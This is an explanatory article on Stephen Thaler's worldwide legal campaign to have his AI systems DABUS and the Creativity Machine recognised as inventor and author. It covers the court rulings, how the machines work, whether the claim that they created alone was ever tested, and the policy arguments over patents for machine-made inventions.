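# Stephen Thaler's DABUS campaign for AI authorship and inventorship

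## Who is Stephen Thaler, and what has he asked for?

Stephen Thaler is an American computer scientist who since 2018 has asked patent and copyright offices to recognise machines he built as inventors and authors, and to grant him the rights to their work. The patent applications are for a food container and a flashing light, which Thaler says DABUS invented on its own. DABUS is an AI system whose name stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". The copyright applications are for a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", which he says one of his machines produced with no human author.

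Almost every office and court has refused to list a machine as an inventor or author. South Africa granted a patent with DABUS as inventor in 2021, and courts in Germany and Switzerland later let Thaler proceed by naming himself as the inventor. His American cases ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear the patent case in April 2023 and the copyright case on 2 March 2026. Cases continue elsewhere, including a copyright appeal that the Delhi High Court took up in November 2026.

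### The people behind the cases

Thaler comes from Missouri and runs a company called Imagination Engines. Proskauer, a law firm that has followed the litigation, describes him as a physicist. In *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, which opened his American patent suit, Thaler (2020) said his business was developing AI whose output could be patented even though no human legally qualifies as the inventor. DABUS is one of these systems. His American copyright application lists an earlier one, the Creativity Machine, as the author. Both are built from neural networks, programs that learn patterns by adjusting the strength of many small connections.

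The legal campaign is largely the work of Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey in England, who is also a physician and practises law in both countries. He leads the Artificial Inventor Project, the group of lawyers that runs Thaler's cases. In December 2019 Abbott listed five colleagues, each at a different firm. The project now names lawyers in Brazil, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and several other places. Abbott himself argued the patent appeal in Washington in June 2022, was one of Thaler's two advocates in London in July 2025, and appeared for Thaler in the Delhi High Court in *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026).

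The people bringing these cases describe them as test cases. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Pursues Copyright Challenge Over Denial of AI-Generated Work Registration* quotes Abbott calling the copyright suit "a pro bono legal test case", which ordinarily means that the lawyers charge their client nothing. (The suit also asked the court to award Thaler attorneys' fees, which the government would have paid.) Abbott said the aim was to get guidance for people who make things with AI and to start a discussion about what the rules should be.

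That explains why Thaler chose not to put his own name on the forms, which would be strange for an ordinary inventor. He asserted in his complaint that if he had named himself, he would have had two American patents or been well on the way to them. This was a guess, because the US patent office never examined the inventions themselves. India's patent office did, and objected in 2026 that they lacked an inventive step. But Thaler was probably right that nobody would have questioned the name.

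### What patents and copyrights protect

A patent protects an invention, meaning a product or a way of doing something. The owner can stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited period, usually twenty years from filing. In return, the owner has to publish how it works. Most patent offices grant a patent only after an examiner has checked that the invention is new, would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field, and could be made or used in industry.

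ThePrint's *AI-generated art covered by India's copyright law?* defines copyright as a legal right of the creators of literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works and the producers of films. Copyright covers the particular expression, not the idea, so a second artist may paint the same subject but may not copy the first artist's painting. It normally begins when the author makes the work, without examination. Registration mainly gives the owner evidence of the right and, in the United States, lets the owner sue.

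In both patent and copyright law, the person who creates something often doesn't own the rights to it. An engineer may invent a pump, for example, while the employer holds the patent. *Intervention for the Second Session of the WIPO Conversation on AI* (Abbott, 2020) and an earlier magazine article reprinted with it stress that an inventor need not own any rights and that businesses own most patents. Businesses get these patents by contract or because the law gives employers the rights to their employees' inventions. American copyright law goes further by treating the employer as the author, as well as the owner, of a "work made for hire".

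Patent offices ask for an inventor's name partly to give credit, so an engineer is named on the patent even if the company gets the money. The name also matters for ownership, because the right to a patent starts with the inventor and any other applicant has to explain how they acquired it. Under a single provision of British law, the applicant must identify the person "whom he believes to be the inventor" and, if that is someone else, say where the applicant's own right comes from. If the applicant fails to do this in time, the office treats the application as withdrawn.

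Offices rarely check whether the named inventor or author is the real one. Under their manual, American patent examiners are to presume that the named inventor is correct, and copyright registration relies on similar trust in the applicant. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, Israel and Austria do not require an applicant to disclose an inventor, while Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they allow a company to be one.

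### The two inventions and the picture

The first invention is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, meaning a shape with similar detail at several scales. The wall is roughly the same thickness throughout, so each pit on the outside forms a bulge on the inside, and vice versa. Containers of this shape can lock together when the bulges of one fit into the pits of another. According to the application, the shape also improves grip and speeds up heat transfer into and out of the contents.

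The second is a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention, for example in an emergency. Thaler calls it a "neural flame". It pulses about four times per second, but unevenly. The application gives the "fractal dimension" of the pulse train as about one-half. On that scale an isolated point is zero and an unbroken line is one, so one-half describes pulses that bunch together, with gaps of many different lengths between the bunches. This rhythm is meant to trigger whatever in a human or a machine notices anomalies, so that the light stands out among competing lights.

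"A Recent Entrance to Paradise" is an image of railway tracks running under overgrown stone arches. Thaler's American application credits it to the Creativity Machine. According to Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*, his Indian application for the same picture lists DABUS as the author. Thaler also combined the two names on a British patent form from 2019, where he referred to "the creativity machine DABUS".

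### How the applications travelled

Thaler filed a patent application for the container at the UK Intellectual Property Office on 17 October 2018 and one for the light on 7 November 2018. He filed matching applications at the European Patent Office (EPO) on the same two days (Lambert, 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither office required an inventor's name at filing. On the British forms he stated only that he was not the inventor, and the examiner told him he had sixteen months to say who was.

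The choice of Britain was tactical. According to the project, the British office can assess whether an invention is new and non-obvious before it settles formalities such as inventorship, so the lawyers could get a view on the merits first and raise DABUS afterwards. The project says both applications had passed this preliminary examination before DABUS was named. The dates in Thaler's complaint support this only for the container. The office reported no further objections to the container on 12 July 2019, and Thaler named DABUS on both applications on 23 July. It did not report the same for the light until 9 October. The examiner could not complete either examination at that stage, because some checks had to wait until after publication.

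According to the High Court of Justice's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Thaler named DABUS as the inventor on the forms that July and claimed the right to a patent through his ownership of it. After the examiner objected, Thaler filed amended forms in August, adding that he could not identify any person as an inventor because DABUS had conceived each invention alone.

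By then he had also filed a US application for each invention, on 29 July 2019. On the American data sheet, he entered the inventor's given name as "[DABUS]" and family name as "(Invention generated by artificial intelligence)".

The filing that carried the campaign furthest was a 17 September 2019 application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), combining both inventions. A PCT application secures one filing date, and the applicant can then pursue it country by country. There is no world patent, so each national or regional office makes its own decision. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026), a survey by the United Nations agency that administers the treaty, reproduces the inventor entry: "DABUS, The Invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence". An accompanying declaration gave DABUS a street address in St. Charles, Missouri.

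WIPO processed the application normally and published it on 23 April 2020, one day after the US patent office's final refusal. Publication was no verdict on DABUS. Under the treaty, even a missing inventor's name does no harm at the international stage where national law lets the applicant supply it later. The publication number is WO 2020/079499. (The 2025 British judgment prints it as 2020/074499, which looks like a misprint, since Thaler's complaint and the project both give the other number.)

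The project counts 18 jurisdictions in all:

- in Europe, the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland and the EPO;
- in the Americas, the United States, Canada and Brazil;
- in Asia and the Middle East, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel and Saudi Arabia;
- Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

It simplifies by tracing all of these to the single PCT application. The American applications predate that application, as do two that Thaler filed in Israel in August 2019. Britain received applications for the inventions twice, first directly and then through the treaty in April 2021.

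The copyright campaign is much smaller. ThePrint counts two countries, the United States and India. Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office in 2018, lost before its Review Board in February 2022 and sued that June. He filed the Indian application on 3 May 2022, according to the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026). The office had still not decided it almost four years later, in April 2026, when the Delhi High Court directed it to do so.

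### What Thaler claimed, and what he did not

Every application names a machine as inventor or author and Thaler as the person who should hold the rights. Much of the early reaction assumed that he wanted a machine to own a patent, which he never asked for. "No one is saying an AI would own a patent," Abbott told a WIPO meeting in July 2020, adding that machine rights "would not make sense".

Thaler built, trained, owned and ran DABUS. He claimed that nobody, himself included, had used inventive skill on the inventions he credited to it. On his account, the machine had only general training in the field, had not been told what problem to solve, and picked out the new and useful result by itself. He did not claim that DABUS was a legal person or that its inventions appeared without human involvement. The courts mostly assumed his account was correct without testing it.

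Thaler's harder task was to explain how he acquired the rights, since he says he did not make the inventions and DABUS cannot own or sign anything. His explanation varied by forum. At the European Patent Office, he first described himself as the machine's employer and later as its successor in title. In the United States, he signed an assignment on behalf of DABUS, transferring the rights to himself. He has relied most on accession, the property rule under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf.

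In some places, he has since offered his own name as inventor, usually as a fallback, after a patent office objected to DABUS or a court ruled against it. He did so in Britain on 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the Supreme Court, but attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria".

### Timeline

In March 2026 the project still listed patent appeals in Canada, Brazil, China, South Korea and New Zealand. It also listed Singapore as pending, but WIPO's later survey records that application as abandoned in September 2023. The main events in both campaigns are these:

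- **October–November 2018:** Thaler files the British and European patent applications. In the same year he asks the US Copyright Office to register the picture.
- **July–September 2019:** He names DABUS as inventor in Britain, then files in the United States and under the PCT.
- **December 2019–April 2020:** The British, European and American patent offices turn him down.
- **July 2021:** South Africa grants a patent with DABUS as inventor. An Australian judge also accepts DABUS, but an appeal court reverses that ruling in April 2022.
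- **February 2022:** The US Copyright Office's Review Board upholds its refusal to register the picture.
- **24 April 2023:** The US Supreme Court declines to hear the patent case.
- **20 December 2023:** The UK Supreme Court dismisses Thaler's patent appeal.
- **June 2024 and June 2025:** The highest German civil court, then a Swiss federal court, reject DABUS but accept Thaler as inventor.
- **September 2025 and February 2026:** The English High Court, then the EPO's appeal board, rule against applications naming Thaler as inventor.
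- **December 2025–April 2026:** An Israeli court, Japan's Supreme Court and India's patent office rule against the patent applications.
- **2 March 2026:** The US Supreme Court declines to hear the copyright case, which Thaler had lost on appeal.
- **31 August 2026:** India's Registrar of Copyrights refuses to register the picture. The Delhi High Court takes up Thaler's appeal in November.

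## How do the machines work, and has anyone tested the claim that they created alone?

Both machines depend on an idea that Thaler patented in 1997. When random noise disturbs a trained neural network, the network produces variations on what it has learned, and a second network can pick out the useful ones. The Creativity Machine does this with two networks, and DABUS with a great many. NIPC Law's *Thaler v The Comptroller* (2020) reports that Thaler has described DABUS "as a type of 'Creativity Machine'", which may be why people mix up the two names.

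Thaler's patents explain the design in some detail, but they can't show how a particular invention came about. The courts had only his word for that.

### The Creativity Machine

Thaler found the idea by damaging networks. In the 1980s he designed neural networks for McDonnell Douglas, a defence contractor, to help grow diamonds with lasers, and in the evenings he experimented at home. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of its connections. *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, Weber's April 2023 profile in The Economist, reports that on Christmas Eve 1988 Thaler was destroying a network that had learned Christmas carols. He expected misspellings and jumbled words, but the network produced new lines, such as "All men go to good earth in an eternal silent night".

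He then found that he could get similar results without destroying anything, by adding noise. The abstract of his first patent (US 5,659,666), which his company reproduces in Imagination Engines' *IEI Patents*, sets out the basic arrangement. With details from his later patents, it works like this:

1. Thaler trains a network on examples from some field.
2. A program disturbs the network, for instance by changing some of its weights slightly and then restoring them. Each disturbance can give a different output.
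3. A second network, the critic, scores the outputs and selects the best.
4. If nothing scores well, the critic can turn up the noise.

The amount of noise matters a good deal. Thaler measures it as the average change in the weights:

⟨δw⟩ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight's normal value, wᵢ′ is its value during the disturbance, and N is the number of weights. At low noise, the network mostly repeats what it has learned. Just above a critical level, it produces what Thaler calls mildly false memories, which are close enough to the originals to be plausible and different enough to sometimes be useful. At higher levels it produces nonsense. The critic searches the narrow band between repetition and nonsense.

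In this first version, both networks stopped learning once Thaler had trained them. His second patent, *Device for the autonomous bootstrapping of useful information* (US 7,454,388, 2008), describes a version in which both keep learning. The first network trains on outputs that turn out well, so that later ideas can build on them, and the critic learns to predict which outputs will do well.

One of his examples is a six-legged robot learning to walk. The robot has twelve motors, and each movement takes them through four successive positions, so the first network outputs 48 numbers. Its weights start out random, so the first movements are random too. A sonar measures how far the robot travels. When a movement carries it forward by more than a set distance, the first network trains on that movement and the critic learns how far it went. Thaler reports that the robot began to develop a forward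 gait after four minutes.

No person judged the robot's steps, but in another example from the same patent, a crime victim rates faces that the first network generates, moving a slider to show how closely each resembles the attacker. The critic learns to predict the victim's ratings and can eventually rate new faces without the victim. Thaler's patent claims expressly cover scoring by humans. So even if a Creativity Machine did produce something, a person may have decided which outputs were good.

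In Soho the Dog's *The merry go round broke down* (2007), a music blogger argued that Thaler's own taste filtered the output of a Creativity Machine that composed music. On the blogger's account, the machine kept trying permutations until Thaler reliably smiled.

Thaler credited the machine long before the patent cases. In a 2004 newspaper profile, hosted online by the University of Missouri–St. Louis, he called himself "the man behind the curtain". The profile named the program as the real inventor of the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush, among other things. Thaler showed Weber a contract from Gillette, but Weber claimed only that the company used a Creativity Machine to help devise the brush.

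### DABUS

In a design with two networks, the critic has more trouble keeping up as the generating network grows. To address this, Thaler split the generating side into many small networks, or modules, and had a separate system monitor them. He described this design in his 2015 patent application for DABUS, *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience* (US 2015/0379394), on which he named himself as the inventor.

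In the basic version, each module learns to copy patterns of one kind. The distance between the pattern that goes in and the pattern that comes out is the reconstruction error:

δ = |P_in − P_out|

A network trained on faces will copy a new face with little error, but a picture of a foot with much more. DABUS uses this error to link ideas and to detect new ones.

Suppose noise causes one module to put out a pattern. The system broadcasts the pattern until it reaches another module that can copy it with a small error. That module broadcasts its own version, a third module responds, and so on. Thaler treats the resulting chain as an idea. He gave Weber a simplified example, in which one module has trained on wheels and another on axles. Both respond to an axle, because both have learned something about roundness, and so they join up. With millions of modules, he said, DABUS could learn to assemble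 a whole car and then, with enough noise, suggest new ones. (It has not invented any cars.)

The modules can train while they link, which makes the same chain more likely to form again. In one version, the connection between modules i and j changes in proportion to

(½ − δᵢ)(½ − δⱼ)

If both modules copy the pattern well, both errors are close to zero and the connection gets stronger. If one module copies it well but the other's error is above one-half, the product is negative.

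The monitoring system is called the "thalamobot", after the thalamus, a part of the brain. In one arrangement, a screen displays the state of the modules and a camera films the screen at 30 frames per second or more. Weber saw a similar setup when he visited Thaler in October 2022: four computer towers and a camera filming a set of screens, which had blocky red lines creeping across them.

Thaler gives the thalamobot two ways of spotting a new idea. One is a filter network trained on familiar activity, which reproduces unfamiliar activity badly. The other is timing, because he reports that a network under noise produces memories at a fairly even rate but new patterns slowly and irregularly. He measures the irregularity as a fractal dimension, a quantity that also appears in his application for the flashing light.

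Critic networks then evaluate the new chain. If it connects to modules that predict some benefit, which Imagination Engines calls "hot buttons", the thalamobot triggers training that strengthens the chain. To remove a bad chain, the system can train one of the chain's modules on the reverse of the pattern it had learned. The module then stops responding to that pattern, which breaks the chain. If no promising chain appears, the thalamobot can raise the noise.

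The filter tests whether a chain is new by comparing it only with what the system has already learned, whereas a patent examiner has to compare an invention with everything that is public. DABUS could therefore flag as new an idea that any packaging designer would recognise.

### From a sentence to a container

Thaler told Weber that DABUS came up with the container in 2018 while linking concepts under noise, with no instruction to invent anything. Its output began "Food drink in fractal bottle" and went on "increase surface area making faster heat transfer for warming cooling convenience pleasure".

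This looks like the kind of chain that Thaler describes in his patent application. It begins by combining food, drink, fractals and bottles, and then adds the consequences, a larger surface and faster heat transfer. It ends in "convenience" and "pleasure", the sort of benefits that would cause the system to strengthen the chain.

But the patent application contains a lot more than this sentence, which doesn't mention the pits and bulges, the locking, or grip.

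In Patentology's *Profile of the Creator of AI ‘Inventor’ DABUS Raises More Questions* (2023), patent attorney Mark Summerfield questioned whether DABUS had invented the fractal bottle alone. He thought its output was barely a coherent sentence and fell far short of explaining how to make the bottle. Someone had to work out what a fractal bottle is and how to use the fractal to increase the surface area. If Thaler did that, Summerfield argued, he is the inventor, just as he would be if something in nature had given him the idea.

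The objection seems right, given what Thaler has told Weber. But DABUS may have produced more than the sentence, such as a drawing or a set of dimensions, which would weaken the objection considerably. When the University of Surrey announced the project, it said more loosely that the output of DABUS "formed the basis for" the two applications, which would allow for people having supplied the rest.

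### What Thaler says about his own part

Thaler accepts that a person can sometimes be the inventor of something a machine produces. In the statement he filed with his British forms, which the High Court of Justice quotes, he said the person might qualify by writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing the data skilfully, or recognising that the output was inventive. He denied that any of these applied to DABUS.

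Thaler went further in a formal declaration of April 2021, which appears in the High Court of New Zealand's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2023). He declared that neither he nor anyone else had contributed to the inventions, and that he had no expertise in designing containers or lights. He said that DABUS had trained on "general information from various knowledge domains", had then used a "self-critiquing" faculty to decide which of its early concepts were worth developing, and had identified the results as likely to be new.

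There are a few difficulties with this account:

- **The training.** In Britain, Thaler said the machine had general knowledge "in the field", which sounds narrower than "various knowledge domains". And according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Federal Court of Australia finds an artificial intelligence system can be an inventor*, DABUS learned partly through supervised learning, in which somebody supplies the right answers. This doesn't flatly contradict the New Zealand declaration, where Thaler described the process as "ultimately" unsupervised. But it makes the choice of examples important.
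- **The light.** Its central idea resembles one that Thaler already had. By January 2015 he had written that an irregular rhythm with a low fractal dimension is a sign of new ideas forming in a network. The light flashes in such a rhythm, and the Artificial Inventor Project describes it as imitating the rhythm of creative thought in the brain. DABUS might have arrived at this by itself, perhaps because its own filters look for such rhythms. Still, Thaler knew more about the subject than "no expertise" in lighting suggests.
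- **Who recognised the inventions.** A Swiss court held in 2025 that Thaler did, and that he had influenced DABUS by supplying data and training. In his British statement, he had said that the machine did the recognising.

The last point is hard to resolve from the design alone. DABUS may well have strengthened the container chain before Thaler saw it, but he still had to read the output, understand it and decide it was worth a patent application.

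### The claim that DABUS has feelings

Thaler also believes that DABUS is sentient. He told Weber that it has sensory experiences, dreams and a stream of consciousness, and that it might suffer from loneliness. In his theory, a feeling is a chain that forms in reaction to another chain, the way a thought might set off a series of pleasant or stressful memories. In the 2015 application, he equated such a reaction with consciousness in one place but wrote in another that the machine simulates the feeling. His company, Imagination Engines, has since dropped that caution, writing in *The Recent Leap from Conscious to Sentient Machines* that the technology "develops subjective feelings for what it senses and imagines".

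Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, told Weber that most arguments for AI sentience are "complete nonsense". Koch thinks an AI can be judged by what it does, but that performing well doesn't prove it is conscious, because consciousness depends on what something is. He added that his "BS detectors scream" after he looked through Thaler's website.

Andreas Mershin, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more sympathetic. He works with Thaler on a system for detecting cancer by smell, and Weber reports that DABUS identified prostate cancer from urine samples with over 95 per cent accuracy. Mershin thinks the talk of consciousness distracts people from useful work like this. Thaler briefly conceded to Weber that he might be projecting himself onto the machine.

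The patent claims don't depend on whether the machine has feelings, because feelings are neither necessary nor sufficient for inventing something like a new container.

### Why nobody checked

The British patent office took Thaler's account as true, and so did every court that heard his appeal. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin explained that the office could not question Thaler's factual claims. Whether DABUS created the inventions "has therefore never been investigated". Patent offices don't have the resources to investigate every applicant's account, and in this case there was no need, because the judges held that an inventor must be human. The applications therefore failed even if everything Thaler said was correct.

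The courts did not find that DABUS was incapable of inventing, either. According to Bird & Bird's *Patents*, the judge who heard the first British appeal in 2020 said explicitly that the ruling should not be read as suggesting this.

Some later accounts present the assumption that DABUS created alone as fact. The New Zealand judgment opens by stating that DABUS "autonomously created" the container, though the evidence it quotes is Thaler's own declaration. Guinness World Records' *First AI inventor* also credits DABUS with coming up with both inventions, but neither account independently confirms the claim.

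The Swiss court is a partial exception because it reached a view about Thaler's role. But the English judge who summarised its ruling in 2025 mentioned no inspection of the machine or its records.

### The conflicting accounts of the picture

There is even less evidence about how "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" was made. Thaler's American and Indian applications credit different machines. He told Weber that DABUS made the picture in 2012, and Weber writes that DABUS also chose the title. The earliest filing behind the DABUS patent application dates from January 2014. An early version of DABUS could have been running by 2012, or Thaler could be using the newer name for an older machine. He regards one machine as a type of the other, so he may not see a contradiction.

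Accounts also differ on whether Thaler prompted the machine. After the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* stated that Thaler "provided prompts to his AI system" and did not edit the result. The firm then spoke to Thaler and, relying on his account, reported in an updated version, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), that he neither prompted the system nor altered the image.

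Thaler is probably right that he didn't type in a description, as people do with today's image generators. His patents describe machines that run on noise and need no such instruction. But someone still had to choose the training material, start the machine and pick an image to keep. The Indian case papers refer to photographs used in training, and Thaler's own memories may also have played a part. Weber points out that the railway tunnel in the picture resembles one that Thaler remembers seeing when he nearly died at the age of two. The resemblance could be a coincidence, or it could reflect the images he gave the machine or which of its pictures he liked.

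### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be records from the time. A dated log of everything DABUS produced in 2018 would show whether it produced anything besides the sentence about the bottle. Drafts of the patent application would show who added the pits and bulges. The original picture file and the program that made it should establish when the picture was made and by which machine, and the training photographs would show how much the picture differs from them.

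A complete log would also show how much Thaler threw away. Weber notes that DABUS generates "a lot of drivel". If Thaler read thousands of outputs and chose two, he did much of the selecting that he credits to the machine. If DABUS had ranked those two at the top before he looked, his account would be much stronger.

Some of this material may still exist. King & Wood Mallesons report that Thaler owns the copyright in the DABUS source code, so there is code an expert could examine. The Guinness entry describes another network that absorbs the system's ideas and serves as a "witness" that people can query later. A copy saved in 2018 might help, although a network's answers would be weaker evidence than an ordinary log because later training could have changed them.

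An independent team could also run DABUS again. Because the noise is random, it would not produce the same container unless Thaler had saved the exact state of the system and the random numbers. The team could choose the training material, run the machine without intervening, and have people outside the project assess everything it ranked highly. Good results would show that DABUS can invent without Thaler's help, but not that it did so in 2018. Repeated failure would make his story less believable.

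## What is the argument for crediting the machine, and what is said against it?

The policy argument behind the campaign assumes only that some machines, now or later, produce inventions for which no human qualifies as the inventor. It doesn't depend on whether DABUS invented the container. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), his book on AI and the law, Abbott argues that in such cases the law should allow a patent, the application should name the machine as inventor, and the machine's owner should own the patent. The case for allowing a patent is much stronger than the case for the other two proposals.

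In an article he sent to the US patent office with his comments on AI, Abbott (2019) imagines someone asking an AI for a phone battery that lasts twice as long and getting back a finished design. That person only set a task, which doesn't usually make someone an inventor. The programmers may never have thought about batteries, and Abbott compares them to an inventor's teachers and parents. If the law credited whoever first saw that the design was good, the inventor might be an intern who happened to read it.

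Something like this may already have happened. Lessig, Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues (2023), in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, report that Siemens struggled to patent several inventions in 2019 because it couldn't identify a human inventor. Their paper is a friend-of-the-court brief, in which outsiders advise a court. According to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*, three groups filed such briefs when Thaler took his patent case to the US Supreme Court, all supporting him. This is weak evidence of general opinion, because his opponents had already won and had no reason to ask for another hearing.

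Lessig and colleagues overstated the case when they called it undisputed that AI had been inventing since 1983. Three months later, Senator Thom Tillis suggested in a written question to Abbott (2023) that AI speeds up innovation but "does not itself innovate", and Abbott had to argue the point.

### Rewarding the people behind the machine

Techdirt, a technology blog, objected to the Lessig brief on the grounds that governments grant patents to encourage invention, and a machine needs no encouragement. Abbott had already accepted in 2019 that machines don't care about patents, but he argued that the people who build, own and use them do. If a machine's output can be patented, the machine is worth more and people will build more of them. Companies also won't have to use human researchers for a job that a machine does better just to be sure of a patent.

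But builders may not need the extra reward. They can already patent the machine itself, charge others to use it, or sell the products it designs. *AI-Generated Inventions* (De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2024) finds no clear economic answer. If a machine costs a lot to build and rivals can freely copy everything it designs, too few people may build one. But once the machine exists, each invention costs almost nothing, and a patent on every one looks like a windfall.

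Lessig and colleagues warned that refusing these patents would put billions of dollars of investment at risk, but their own figures show little sign of this. Investment in AI drug discovery rose from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $5.2 billion in 2021, although the US patent office had rejected DABUS as an inventor in April 2020. Investors may have assumed that there would always be a chemist to name as the inventor, so the figures don't prove that patents are irrelevant. But they suggest that few investors were counting on naming a machine.

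The briefs also appeal to national competition. Picht (2023), in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, written with a Brooklyn law clinic that advises start-ups, argued that the refusal undermined federal efforts to promote AI and would send companies abroad. But a company can seek a patent in another country without moving its laboratory there, as Thaler did when he applied around the world from Missouri. Abbott (2023) made a better version of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee, testifying that if the United States refuses such patents, it can't expect other countries to grant them to American firms.

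In his 2016 article *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, Abbott concedes that programmers also work out of curiosity or for their reputations, that firms might profit without patents, and that nobody has good data on the effects. He still expects a net gain, because more money usually produces more effort. That's plausible, but the extra inventions would also have to be worth more than the competition the patents prevent.

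### Bringing secrets into the open

Patent owners have to publish their inventions, and Abbott argues that without patents, the owners of inventive machines will keep the results secret. Techdirt and Matt Lane, a patent policy expert whom it quotes, doubt this. Competitors can take most products apart and see how they work. Engineers also learn little from patents, which are full of legal jargon, and reading one can increase their liability if they later infringe it.

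The inventions in Thaler's patent applications are poor examples for Abbott's point about secrecy. Anyone holding the container can see the shape of its wall, and anyone with a light sensor can time the flashes. Secrecy is more realistic for something like a manufacturing process, which a company can use out of public view.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues give a better reason to worry about secrecy, which is that secrets are hard to sell. A buyer wants to see the invention before paying, but after seeing it may not need to pay. Patents help with this and also let buyers find inventions they didn't know about. The article cites Hegde and Luo, who found that licensing deals came sooner once the United States began publishing applications 18 months after filing instead of when it granted the patent. The difficulty of selling secrets would matter more if some firms specialised in running invention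 machines and left the manufacturing to others.

Some owners might publish without any reward. A project called All Prior Art already puts machine-generated ideas into the public record, and a company could do the same to stop rivals from patenting them.

### Paying for development

The case for patents is most convincing where inventing is cheap and turning the invention into a product is expensive. Abbott gave the Senate the example of drugs. Even if an AI could easily design a cancer treatment, somebody would have to pay for clinical trials, and few companies will do that if a rival can sell the same drug as soon as regulators approve it. An estimate in his 2016 article puts the average cost of a new drug at $2.55 billion, with only about 31 per cent of this going on work before human testing. (Other researchers dispute the total.)

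Some historical evidence supports this. Before 1980, the US government usually kept the patents on research it had funded and offered only non-exclusive licences, so no company could keep competitors out. According to a government report that De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite, fewer than 5 per cent of 28,000 such patents had been licensed, against 25 to 30 per cent where the government had let companies keep the rights. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because companies had more reason to keep the rights to inventions that already looked valuable. But university licensing revenue also grew after the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let universities patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively.

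None of this reasoning depends on who or what made the invention, so it helps Abbott more than the argument about rewarding builders does. But it doesn't quite establish that the reward should be a patent. If the aim is to fund trials, a government could give exclusive selling rights to the company that completes them, whoever found the drug. Abbott accepts that this may be necessary in the long term. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that a government could auction the right to develop an invention, and they think the overall case for patents on what machines invent is an "uneasy case".

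### Too many patents

If a machine can invent almost for free, its owner could apply for thousands of patents. Lane, whom Techdirt quotes, fears that rich companies would crowd everyone else out of whole fields. He points out that the drug company AbbVie set up a programme that rewarded its scientists for patentable ideas about Humira, a drug it already sold. An AI could produce such ideas much faster.

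De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect long queues at patent offices and many overlapping patents, which a manufacturer has to clear before it can sell a product. Patent offices faced a smaller version of this in the 1990s, when DNA sequencing became easier and applications for gene fragments surged. The US office estimated that a single examiner would need more than 90 years to work through its queue.

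Refusing to accept a machine as inventor does little to prevent large numbers of AI-generated patent applications. A company can file the same applications under an employee's name, and patent offices rarely check whether that employee was the inventor.

Raising the standard of obviousness would probably work better, and Abbott favours it. The "skilled person" who sets the standard is an imaginary average worker in the field. In his 2019 article *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott argues that this person should have AI once average workers use it, and should be an inventive machine once machines do most of the inventing in the field. The patent office might then test an application by checking how easily a standard AI can reproduce the invention. This would block patents on easily reproduced inventions, whether the application names a human or a machine as the inventor.

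The test also has problems. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that it is hard to distinguish the AI that made an invention from the ordinary AI that could have made it. The higher standard would apply even to people without access to AI.

It also weakens the argument about incentives. As machines improve, more of what they invent becomes obvious, until perhaps nothing qualifies for a patent. Abbott told the Senate that such a future was probably distant and that there would be less need for incentives by then. But someone who builds an inventive machine can count on patents only while it stays ahead of the machines everyone else uses.

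### Giving credit honestly

Abbott (2023), in *Progress on AI patent legal cases*, wrote that naming the AI protects the integrity of the patent system and the moral rights of human inventors. If a person can become an inventor by asking a machine to solve a problem, being called an inventor means less for someone who solved one unaided. Naming the machine also tells the public how the invention came about. Nobody in the campaign argues that leaving DABUS off an application would be unfair to DABUS.

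Lessig and colleagues add that the American rules deny a patent to an owner who admits the machine was the inventor, while an owner who claims to be the inventor may later lose the patent.

This is a good argument against giving a false name, but the applicant could be just as honest by leaving the space blank and explaining why. Being named is also worth nothing to a machine. *AI Invents—But Should It Get Patents, Too?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supports machine inventors partly by noting that inventorship is a mark of success and that many companies pay staff a bonus for each patent, but neither would motivate DABUS.

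Naming the machine can also hide what people did. If somebody worked out how to make the fractal bottles lock together, that person gets no credit on a form that names only DABUS. Nelson (2026), in *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, objects more broadly that AI recombines what people have fed into it, so crediting the machine gives it credit for their creativity. That objection seems too strong for inventions, since human inventors also build on earlier work and don't name everyone they learned from.

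Abbott would list the person and the machine together where both contributed, though he admits it may be hard to tell who did what. Naming them honestly would therefore require an investigation of a kind nobody carried out for DABUS. He also proposes that applicants disclose when an AI has done an inventor's work, so that patent offices can see how common this is. An office could require this disclosure without calling the machine an inventor.

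### Protection, naming and ownership

So there are three claims to keep apart:

- the law should protect inventions that machines make;
- the application should name the machine as inventor;
- the machine's owner should hold the right.

Lessig and colleagues argue that without an AI inventor there is no inventor, and so no patent and no owner. That may follow under existing American law, but Congress could allow a patent without recognizing an AI as the inventor. In his answers to the senators, Abbott says Congress could allow an application that names no inventor, a company, a person who doesn't meet the usual test, or an AI. He prefers naming the AI, but told the same subcommittee that any of the alternatives he had discussed would be better than no patent.

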